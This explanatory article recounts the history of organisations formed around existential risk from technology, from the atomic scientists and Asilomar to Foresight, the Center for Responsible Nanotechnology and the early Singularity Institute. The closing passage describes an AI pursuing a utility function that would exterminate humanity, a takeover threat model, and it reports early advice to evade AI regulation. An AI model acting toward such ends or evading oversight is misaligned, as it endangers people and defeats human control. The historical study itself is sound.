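# Organisations working on existential risk from technology: how they were founded and what they first tried to do

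## Existential risk, the commons problem and the example of the atomic scientists

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Since the 1980s, small groups of scientists, philosophers and programmers have founded institutes, charities and companies because they believed new technology poses such risks. The earliest groups worried about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. Later ones turned to artificial intelligence, and a few study every way civilisation might end. Their funding and methods have differed widely, but most found that a laboratory or state does little good by being careful on its own if its rivals gain by being careless. They often described this problem as a tragedy of the commons, an idea borrowed from ecology. They looked for a solution in the example of the physicists who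 had built the atomic bomb and then tried to restrain it.

### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while genocide is local and terminal. He classed a worldwide recession as global but endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, since humanity could eventually recover. Existential risks are both global and terminal. He defined them in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings, so the definition could include whatever might descend from us.

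Global catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would qualify, but would almost certainly not be existential. The US Congress wrote both terms into law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, as the potential for human extinction only. It therefore excludes a permanent worldwide tyranny, which Bostrom's definition includes.

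Philosophers have not settled on a definition of existential catastrophe either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the candidate definitions and asked, among other things, whether a catastrophe should mean a loss of potential or a loss of expected value (the worth of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The two can differ. An event that left a very good future possible but very unlikely would destroy much expected value but, strictly, no potential.

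### Why man-made risks and not asteroids

Asteroids and supervolcanoes could also kill everyone, but the founders mostly passed them over, partly because humanity's long survival suggests that natural risks are low. In an interview for AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord estimates the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century.

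Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, quantified the argument from humanity's long survival, long after the first institutes had acted on a looser version of it. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its 200,000 years so far, and they rule out any higher rate. A less strict threshold, a one-in-ten chance of survival, lowers the ceiling to 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the same threshold gives a ceiling of 1 in 870,000.

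Only survivors can make this calculation, so a long record of survival might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues built four models of this bias. In the simplest, where the ability to make scientific observations arises by chance at a steady rate, the bias always raises the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. This is because, if extinction rates had been very high, most of the few who survived to do science would have developed it quickly and would look back on a short history. The limits fail badly only if scientific observers need a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which the researchers consider implausible.

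No such ceiling exists for dangers our ancestors never faced. Applied to the 81 years since the first atomic bomb, the same formula excludes only yearly rates above about 3 per cent, even on the weaker test. This offers almost no reassurance, but it does not prove danger either. Ord's estimate for all risks together, a 1 in 6 chance of not getting through the next hundred years, is a personal judgement, not the output of a formula. He gave it in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, adding that man-made risks are now far higher than natural ones. Still, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it eliminated virtually everyone, across every environment people inhabit, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

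The other part of the reason is that people can choose not to take the actions that create man-made risks. Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, when some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but nobody could be quite certain beforehand, and a decision has to rest on what the deciders know at the time. For Bostrom, the case also shows why trial and error, the usual way of learning to handle a hazard, is useless for existential risks, since nobody would be left to learn from the error. By 2008 the worry had spread well beyond physics. In the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that threats from biology, computing and environmental science "could be as grave as the bomb".

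### Hardin's pasture and ten developers

Many of the founders used an essay by Garrett Hardin, an American ecologist, to explain why sensible people would make choices that put everyone in danger. The essay, "The Tragedy of the Commons", appeared in the journal *Science* in 1968. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* traces the essay's central example to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who asked in 1832 why the cattle on common pastures were so "puny and stunted".

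A hypothetical pasture is open to all and already carries as many animals as it can feed. A herdsman who adds one more gets the whole gain from that animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, which all the herdsmen share. He therefore benefits from adding it, and then from adding another. Every other herdsman has the same incentive, so they keep adding animals until the grass is gone, even though none of them is stupid or malicious.

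Hardin's real subject was population growth, but an arms race opens the essay. It quotes two American defence scientists, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had judged that the nuclear contest had no technical solution: each side kept gaining military power and losing security. Hardin also distrusted appeals to conscience. People who respond to them hold back, people who don't respond carry on, and in time the second kind have the pasture to themselves. The remedy Hardin proposed was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". (Elinor Ostrom and others later documented many commons whose users had managed them well for centuries without either ruin or a sovereign.)

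The same argument applies to technology, with safety in place of grass. Suppose ten developers are building the same thing. Each can skip its safety work and gain 10 units of benefit from the money and time it saves. But each developer that does so makes a disaster more likely, which reduces the benefit to each of the ten, including itself, by 2 units.

| Others who skip | Result for a developer who skips | Result for a developer who takes care |
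|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −8 |
| 5 | −2 | −10 |
| 9 | −10 | −18 |

If only one developer skips care, it gains 10, loses 2 and ends at 8. Skipping beats care by 8 points in every row, so a developer doesn't need to guess what its rivals will do. All ten therefore skip, and each gains 10 but loses 20, 2 for each developer that skipped, and ends at minus 10. If all had taken care, each would have ended at 0.

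The commons problem is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the standard two-player version, each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off when both do. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on artint.info, presents the commons this way, using an example in which 100 people each gain 10 by driving and each cause 100 of damage, spread evenly over everyone. Each driver gains a net 9 by choosing to drive, but when all of them drive, each ends at minus 90. The section proposes a tax equal to the harm done to others, which is 99 per driver. For the ten developers, that tax would be 18 per skip, though anything above 8 would be enough to deter them.

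A partial agreement also helps. If six of the ten take care and four do not, the six end at minus 8 each, which is better than minus 10. But the agreement is hard to maintain, because any one of the six could defect and end at 0. These results also depend heavily on the example's simplifying assumptions that everyone knows the costs, that the costs fall evenly, and that finishing first brings no special prize. Formal models of technology races drop some of these assumptions, especially the last.

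### A public good that nobody pays for

Bostrom (2002) argued that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which markets undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay for it. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) applied this argument to states, which tend to underinvest in preventing disasters because most of the benefit goes to other countries.

Suppose the same ten developers can each pay 10 towards a shared safety method, and each payment brings every developer a benefit of 2. A developer who pays alone ends at minus 8. If all pay, each ends at plus 10, and if nobody pays, each stays at 0. Whatever the others do, not paying leaves a developer 8 better off, so nobody pays. The incentives are the same as on the common pasture.

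On the pasture, people do something harmful and end up worse off than they started. When nobody pays for a public good, they fail to do something useful and stay where they were. Grass that one cow eats is lost to the others, but a safety method that one laboratory uses is still available to the rest. Most important for anyone founding an institute, a rich outsider can pay for a public good without anybody's consent. A single donor could put up the whole 100 and give the method to all ten developers, but could not be careful on their behalf. Funding can therefore supply missing research, but preventing reckless competition requires an agreement, or somebody with the power to impose one.

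### The *Bulletin* and its Clock

The atomic scientists first tried to persuade the government from the inside. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, sent the Secretary of War a paper now known as the Franck Report. The physicist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Franck Report argued against a surprise attack on Japan and predicted a costly arms race. Two months later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

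The Chicago group then turned to the public. The first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago*, a six-page newsletter, is dated 10 December 1945. Accounts differ on who founded it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer first among the founders, while the Nuclear Museum credits Rabinowitch, John Simpson and Hyman Goldsmith. The museum's version better matches who did the work, since Simpson was the first chairman and Rabinowitch edited the magazine until his death in 1973.

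The coordination strategy, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *About us*, was to urge fellow scientists to help shape policy and to help the public understand what the bombings meant. A sister body, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, set up in Washington to influence officials directly. Beard and Bronson (2023) explain in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that the *Bulletin* stayed in Chicago because its founders thought politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure, and that education was the way to create it. The founders expected the bomb to be only the first of many "dangerous presents from the Pandora's Box of modern ...", a concern that also describes the purpose of most of the later institutes.

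The Doomsday Clock first appeared in 1947 as a cover illustration. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project scientist, drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight, where midnight stood for nuclear apocalypse. She chose the time by eye rather than by calculation, explaining that "it suited my eye" (English, 2024, *A history of the Doomsday Clock in 4 minutes*). Rabinowitch moved the hands to three minutes to midnight after the first Soviet test in 1949, and to two in 1953, after both powers had exploded thermonuclear weapons. According to Physics World, he continued to choose the time until 1973. A board of experts now sets the clock, and has considered climate change since 2007 and disruptive technologies more recently. The hands were furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, and closest in January 2026, when the board set them at 85 seconds.

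The Clock is therefore a published opinion, not a measurement. It has been extraordinarily successful as publicity, but it is harder to establish whether publicity restrained anybody. The best case that it did comes from outside the *Bulletin*, in the 1980s. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled how smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". Sagan described the result in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine, before the scientific paper came out. Critics objected to the crude modelling and even more to the order of publication. But Beard and Bronson report that Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation, and they suggest that this warning may have affected policy more directly than any other of its kind. Gorbachev's compliment to Reagan's countryman is weak evidence, but it is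 more than most campaigns have.

### The plans for international control

While the *Bulletin* was building its readership, some of the same physicists were helping to draft an ambitious plan for international control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a panel under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, completed what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The panel did not believe that inspectors could police a world in which every state ran its own uranium industry. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and operate every plant that could make bomb material, leaving only the safer work to individual nations. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that a government preparing to cheat would first have to seize one, which would warn everyone else.

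In Hardin's terms, this was a plan to give the pasture a single owner. It failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Bernard Baruch presented an American version to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle inspection later. Ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. Historians still argue over whether either government wanted an agreement. International inspection survived in a weaker form in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which checks what states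 do with nuclear material but does not own their plants.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

With the governments deadlocked, a group of eminent scientists appealed directly to the public. The philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London in July 1955. Its eleven signatories included Einstein, who had signed it days before he died. The hydrogen bomb had by then changed the scale of the threat, and the signatories warned that a war fought with such weapons "might possibly put an end to the human race". They particularly stressed the danger of radioactive fallout. One of them, the geneticist Hermann Muller, had won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes mutations. The signatories addressed their readers as members of a species, not of a nation or bloc, and called on scientists from both sides to meet.

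The manifesto changed no policy on its own, but it led to a meeting in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries gathered in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the conferences, and Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project before the bomb was finished, ran them for years. Their method was nearly the opposite of the *Bulletin*'s, since participants came as private individuals and talked off the record. This let Soviet and Western scientists test ideas that no diplomat could yet propose, then take them back to their governments.

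Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with vital background work for three treaties: the Partial Test Ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Nobel committee gave Rotblat and Pugwash the Peace Prize in 1995. Beard and Bronson may not be impartial, since Bronson ran the *Bulletin* when the chapter appeared and Beard worked at the Cambridge centre that Martin Rees, a veteran of Pugwash meetings, had helped to found. The governments that negotiated the treaties also had their own reasons, including the fright of the Cuban missile crisis. Still, something limited the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy thought there might be 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s, but Beard and Bronson count ten that have ever built the weapons, out of perhaps 56 that may have had the capacity at some time.

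The convention on biological weapons is a harder case because it had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it but ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. This is the ten-developer problem with the added difficulty that nobody can see who is skipping. Trust between scientists could help persuade states to sign, but states could not use it to detect cheating.

### Asilomar, 1975

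The biologists who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 had a smaller problem than the atomic scientists and solved more of it. Researchers had just learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared a modified bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. About 140 people, most of them scientists, then spent four days at Asilomar working out how to resume the work.

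They recommended matching precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work required sealed facilities and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments were to be postponed. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared hazards failed to appear.

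This coordination strategy put self-restraint first and rules second, and the people doing the work designed both. They had advantages that the nuclear physicists lacked. Few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly any industry had yet been built on them, and one agency paid for much of the American work. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grant, a penalty that served the same purpose as the charge above 8 in the ten-developer example. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. Critics have complained of that ever since, but it probably made agreement easier.

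### The organisations that followed

The later founders had these precedents to choose from, and they worked in a less settled field. Beard and Torres describe the academic study of existential risk as the product of the last two decades, and divide it into three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the hope of using technology to surpass human limits. Longtermism, an ethical view centred on the value of the far future, shaped the second, and the third brought in disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The main organisations, by year of founding, are:

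- 1986: Foresight Institute (nanotechnology)
- 2000: Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, from 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- 2002: Center for Responsible Nanotechnology
- 2005: Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford
- 2010: DeepMind (AI company)
- 2012: Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, University of Cambridge
- 2014: Future of Life Institute
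- 2015: OpenAI (founded as a non-profit AI laboratory)
- 2021: Anthropic (AI company)

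## The Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. Drexler, an engineer from MIT, was writing about machines that nobody yet knew how to build, and hoped that society could use the time to prepare, whereas the atomic scientists had started to organise when their bomb was almost finished. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the institute was to promote both the technologies in *Engines of Creation* that could vastly improve human life and the book's strategies for avoiding the harm they might do through carelessness, malice or bad luck.

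### Machines that place atoms

In a 1959 lecture the physicist Richard Feynman had suggested that tiny machines might one day build things by moving individual atoms. Drexler turned this into an engineering proposal in a 1981 technical paper and then in the book. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins by following a strand of genetic code. Drexler thought engineers could begin by redesigning proteins, use those to build tougher machines, and after several generations build an "assembler", a device that positions reactive molecules so that they bond where the designer wants. An assembler able to copy itself would be a "replicator".

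In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that machines able to copy themselves would be both cheap and dangerous. He imagined a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to build another. Ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, so one machine would become 2^36, or about 68 billion. Within a day they would weigh a ton, and within two they would outweigh the Earth, if the raw material had not run out long before. Factories that multiply like this could make goods for little more than the cost of the raw materials, and Drexler expected them to bring cheap space travel and medical robots small enough to repair a cell. But replicators that escaped might consume the living world, an accident that came to be known as "gray goo". Drexler warned that they could be "too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop". He was at least as worried about governments, which could use such machines to fight wars or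 control their own people.

### The strategy in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler begins his argument about what to do with evolution. Engineers try out designs, and customers and generals choose the ones that work best, so competition eventually produces any technology that is physically possible and that somebody wants. A worried researcher can refuse to take part, but "in our diverse world, others will carry the work forward". Hardin had raised the same objection to appeals to conscience.

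Drexler thought a national ban would be even worse. Voters can stop research only in countries where they have power, so even a campaign that succeeded in every democracy would hand the lead to a dictatorship. A worldwide ban would avoid that problem if it held, but inspectors would have to find small laboratories whose work looked much like ordinary chemistry and computing, and a government that hid one would gain enormously. Drexler also rejected having one country rush to develop the technology alone, because that would frighten rivals into a crash programme or an attack.

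That left a group of democracies, which would develop the technology together and stay ahead. Drexler wanted a large consortium to do the core work openly, so that outsiders would have less reason to suspect a weapons programme. Its researchers would confine risky experiments to sealed laboratories and release only assemblers limited to making approved products. They would then use their lead to build "active shields", defensive machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators as an immune system does germs. Bostrom later gave the name "differential technological development" to the general policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first.

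The plan works only if the consortium's lead is longer than the time it needs to build the shields. If the shields take three years to build and the consortium is one year ahead, its rivals will have the weapons for two years before anyone has the defence. The plan also requires outsiders to trust the consortium's good intentions, which they may not do. A rival bloc could follow Drexler's reasoning and conclude that it, too, should be first. Several AI companies have since justified their existence in much the same way.

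### Conferences, prizes and a set of rules

Foresight's early work was mostly field-building, which means creating a research field by supplying its concepts, people, money, meetings and reputation. Its first research conference, in Palo Alto in October 1989, brought together protein designers, specialists in moving atoms with microscopes, and people who modelled molecules on computers. Members provided much of Foresight's support, and those who pledged five years of support became Senior Associates, who had their own annual gathering.

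In 1993 the institute gave its first Feynman Prize to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student who had modelled a tool for removing hydrogen atoms from a surface. Nadrian Seeman won the second for building cubes and other shapes out of DNA. Fraser Stoddart, who won in 2007, shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines. In 1996 two entrepreneurs funded a grand prize of $250,000 for anyone who could build both a working robotic arm and a computing device on the nanometre scale, but two decades later nobody had claimed it.

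All of this was meant to speed up the technology, which fitted Drexler's strategy but was awkward for a body that also warned about it. Rules came later, in February 1999, when Drexler, Peterson and at least ten others met for a weekend in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for developers. They modelled these on the American gene-splicing rules that had followed Asilomar. The Foresight Institute noted that privately funded laboratories had kept submitting their experiments for review under those rules even though they didn't have to.

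The drafters' central demand was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They suggested several ways to ensure this:

- Make each device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature.
- Keep the copying instructions outside the device and broadcast them to it.
- Program the device to stop working on a set date.
- Encrypt any blueprint it carries, so that a single copying error scrambles the whole thing and the device cannot evolve.

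Developers were also to keep audit trails and share their manufacturing tools only with others who had accepted the guidelines. Finished products that met the guidelines could go to anyone.

The version published in 2000 had weak enforcement. It relied on self-regulation, with cheaper insurance for developers who complied. Those who refused were to be put at a disadvantage, "if possible", in their access to patents, technology and markets. The drafters thought that later versions might add laboratory certificates, surprise inspections and legal penalties, but they did not endorse a treaty, fearing that only law-abiding countries would obey it.

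Shutting a developer out of patents and markets works like the charge on carelessness in the ten-developer example. But the charge can be no larger than the value of what the compliant developers can withhold. If the careless developer is ahead, it loses nothing by being shut out. The guidelines could therefore work only if Drexler's larger strategy had first put responsible developers in the lead.

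They also had nobody to restrain, because no one in 1999 could build a replicator. The biologists at Asilomar gave up experiments they were already able to do, whereas agreeing not to release a replicator required no sacrifice. By 2004 the designs had changed. Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that year that manufacturers did not need free-roaming replicators, because a desktop factory would be more efficient and safer. The Foresight Institute took up the idea in its revised guidelines, describing factory machines that would be "as inert as a light bulb" if someone pulled them out. This made an accident much less likely but did not address the danger from people who wanted weapons.

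### Bill Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and came away feeling calm about the future. In 1999, a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He reread the book, noticed the chapters on danger, and wrote the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" for Wired (2000).

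Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and enormous plants, while replicators, engineered germs and intelligent robots might require only knowledge, which anyone can copy, and could then copy themselves. He thought Drexler's shield, an immune system for the whole biosphere, would be as dangerous as what it guarded against, because it could malfunction and attack the biosphere. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. He conceded that checking on commercial laboratories would take inspection on an unprecedented scale, which companies and private citizens would resist.

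Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who advised Foresight, answered that relinquishment is useless unless it is total. In an interview excerpted by the institute, he said that if it were 99.99 per cent effective, the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop the technology. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on Foresight's board, thought that dangerous uses would have the advantage only while the technology was young, so limits on research might delay the defences and prolong what he called, in a passage quoted by the institute, the "window of vulnerability".

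In the ten-developer example of the commons problem, the damage adds up gradually, so partial restraint still helps. Merkle made a stronger claim. He assumed that one reckless developer is enough to ruin everyone, which might well be true of something that copies itself. Even so, a ban that failed to stop the last 0.01 per cent could slow them greatly, because they would have to work without help from the rest of the world's scientists. His objection also applies to Foresight's own guidelines, which a determined rogue could ignore just as easily. Foresight's answer was that responsible developers would have defences by then. The disagreement with Joy was therefore about whether those defences would work, and neither side had any evidence.

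The precedent Joy cited doesn't settle the question either. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons convention, as Merkle would have predicted, but the United States suffered no obvious harm from ending its own program.

The two camps were closer than they sounded. Joy joined a Foresight session on the draft guidelines in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, writing in Communications of the ACM, described the guidelines as relinquishment "at the right level", since they ruled out a class of machine but not the whole field.

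### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Chris Phoenix, an inventor who wrote about medical nanotechnology, and Mike Treder, a former manager of technology companies, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002. CRN described its role as mainly educational in its founding announcement (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003). It had no paid staff and relied on small grants and donations. Phoenix and Treder thought molecular manufacturing would arrive soon, whether or not people wanted it. KurzweilAI's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Phoenix as having "very little doubt" that it would arrive within three decades, and perhaps within ten years.

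In *Revolution in a Box*, Cascio (2006) asked them about their greatest concern, and they named military power. They expected the owner of one desktop factory to be able to make thousands more in a day. If each factory took two hours to copy itself, one would become 4,096 in 24 hours, so a country that started a day before its rival would have 4,096 times the capacity for as long as both kept doubling. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years without gaining anything like that advantage. A government that expected its rival to build such factories first would have a strong reason to attack before that happened.

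CRN gave other reasons to think this race would be less stable than the nuclear one. Spies and satellites can find a uranium plant, but they might miss a laboratory. Nuclear weapons leave fallout and destroy what an attacker might want to capture, whereas the new weapons could be precise, and so more tempting to use. An attacker could also put them in place before a war began. Each side would know less about the other's weapons and have less time to respond.

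Phoenix and Treder favoured one development programme over several. KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) quotes their conclusion that an "early, closely guarded, international development program" would probably retain the most control. They wanted it early because advances in chemistry and computing would let more countries do the work alone, and closely guarded because one unrestricted factory, once smuggled out, could supply a black market indefinitely. But they also thought too much restriction would create the demand for that black market, and they wanted the benefits spread widely. In October 2003 they called for a global body to administer the technology. Treder warned in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) that governments might take twenty years to create one.

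Drexler had wanted responsible states to win the race, whereas CRN wanted to avoid a race by giving the technology a single owner, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have done with atomic energy. Phoenix and Treder knew that a single owner could abuse its position, and part of what they meant by "responsible" was preventing a monopoly by any one country, bloc or company. In the 2006 interview they admitted that even a completely locked-down system would not be safe, because the people in charge might be "insanely stupid". By then they hoped that everyone would have at least a basic factory. That hope is compatible with a guarded programme only if engineers can build factories that block the manufacture of weapons and that nobody can unlock.

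No government adopted the plan. CRN briefed the US Environmental Protection Agency, recruited more than 60 experts to a task force and gathered about 20 of their essays for an academic journal in 2006. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by Treder and Phoenix, still warned of a fast arms race that could end in global war. CRN became inactive around 2010.

### Smalley, and where the money went

Both organisations' main obstacle was that most scientists did not believe assemblers were possible. The leading sceptic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. He had once talked enthusiastically about building things one atom at a time. But the Foresight Institute noted that, in a report on the new American nanotechnology programme, he called self-replicating robots "an impossible, childish fantasy". In *Scientific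 American* in September 2001, he gave two reasons why assemblers could not work. An assembler would have to control every atom around the one it was placing, and the "fingers" needed to do this would not fit into so small a space. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were holding.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, reminding Smalley of his own remark that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong". He argued that an assembler doesn't need fingers, because it brings two reactive molecules together at the right place and angle and they react by ordinary chemistry, as in a ribosome. Smalley objected that biological machines work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his machines would not be biological and would work without water. The exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published that December, ended with Smalley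 accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to Drexler's proposal, which had never included them. But Smalley was right that nobody had shown how to get from ribosomes to a factory that builds things out of diamond. A 2006 National Research Council review concluded that no one could yet reliably predict how well such systems would work, and recommended experiments.

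The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and defined nanotechnology by size, as work on structures up to about 100 nanometres across. That definition covered coatings, powders, sensors and computer chips, most of which had nothing to do with assemblers. The federal government spent more than $8 billion on the initiative in less than a decade. Drexler argued, without success, that molecular machines should be a central priority.

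Drexler blamed the fear of gray goo, and he was probably partly right. Scientists asking Congress for money had good reason to distance themselves from a technology that, according to Joy, might end the world. If so, the warnings helped to cut off funding for the technology and made respectable researchers reluctant to discuss its risks. But by 2005 Foresight also recognised that the lack of a clear path from the laboratory to the factory was weakening its case. It spent the next two years producing a technical roadmap with the Waitt Family Foundation and Battelle, a large research contractor. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found only a few small non-profits working explicitly on the subject and little attention to it in universities, although enabling fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active.

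### From nanotechnology to AI

Drexler moved to Oxford in the early 2010s, joined the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote increasingly about AI. Foresight stayed in California but also turned towards AI. Both had long been interested in the subject. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines, which Drexler expected to do the design work for molecular factories. In May 2000 the first post on Foresight's blog announced a paper on building an AI that could rewrite its own code. Ten years later the institute held a conference on the links between molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

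Allison Duettmann, who now runs the institute, says it chooses among the book's many technologies partly by how much attention each already gets. In 2025 and 2026 its grants were largely for AI, and it offered researchers money, office space and computing power at centres in San Francisco and Berlin. It invited projects in areas including computer security, cooperation between AI systems, brain research and longevity, and listed molecular nanotechnology among the things AI might help to build.

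## The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In May 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer aged 20, rushed to finish a paper on self-redesigning AI in time for a Foresight gathering. There he discussed starting an organisation with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that July, and Brian Atkins provided the first money. According to MIRI, the institute's name since 2013, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that such an AI would probably kill everyone unless its makers first solved a problem that hardly anyone was working on.

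### Outrunning nanotechnology

The writer Vernor Vinge used "Singularity" to mean the moment when technology produces minds smarter than ours, after which nobody can predict what happens. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained how to bring it about on purpose. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program less clever than a person but able to improve its own design, then use its new abilities to improve it again. Volunteers around the world would write the core as open-source software, which anyone may read and change. Companies would help develop it because even an early version could find mistakes in their programs. A non-profit institute, starting with one or two full-time developers, would fund the prototype and eventually the final version.

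Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010 and would have preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, Drexler's subject, was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. Drexler had hoped that a group of democracies would develop nanotechnology first and build defences, whereas Yudkowsky hoped to hand the problem to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He advised supporters to resist or evade regulation of AI, and thought a hostile law might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

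This technology race was not between AI developers. Yudkowsky then believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, as he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, from his 2008 series of essays about his earlier mistakes. If he had been correct, it would not have mattered who built the first one. Developers would have had no commons problem, because each would have helped all the others by going faster.

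### How the institute changed its mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. They would then have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival that respected their wishes. Atkins, who was paying for the work, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky thought this was a small flaw in his theory, but he began working out how programmers could give an AI a morality in case it failed to discover one.

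The result, in June 2001, was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long technical document that described the goals and mental structure a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need. Researchers now call the wider task alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. At the time, Yudkowsky regarded Friendliness as a contingency plan. He recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that the institute still planned to start programming as soon as it had enough money, and that he kept repeating the standard arguments against relinquishment, Bill Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous research. That spring he wrote in a Foresight Institute notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. The Singularity Institute had also begun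 to urge other projects to adopt Friendly AI.

*My Naturalistic Awakening* attributes his final change of mind to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a device that forced a particular outcome without thinking. He compared the device with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI would do this with a model of what each action leads to and a "utility function", a rule that scores the outcomes. It would steer towards whatever scored highest, and more intelligence would only make it better at steering. He looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have exterminated humanity, turning everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

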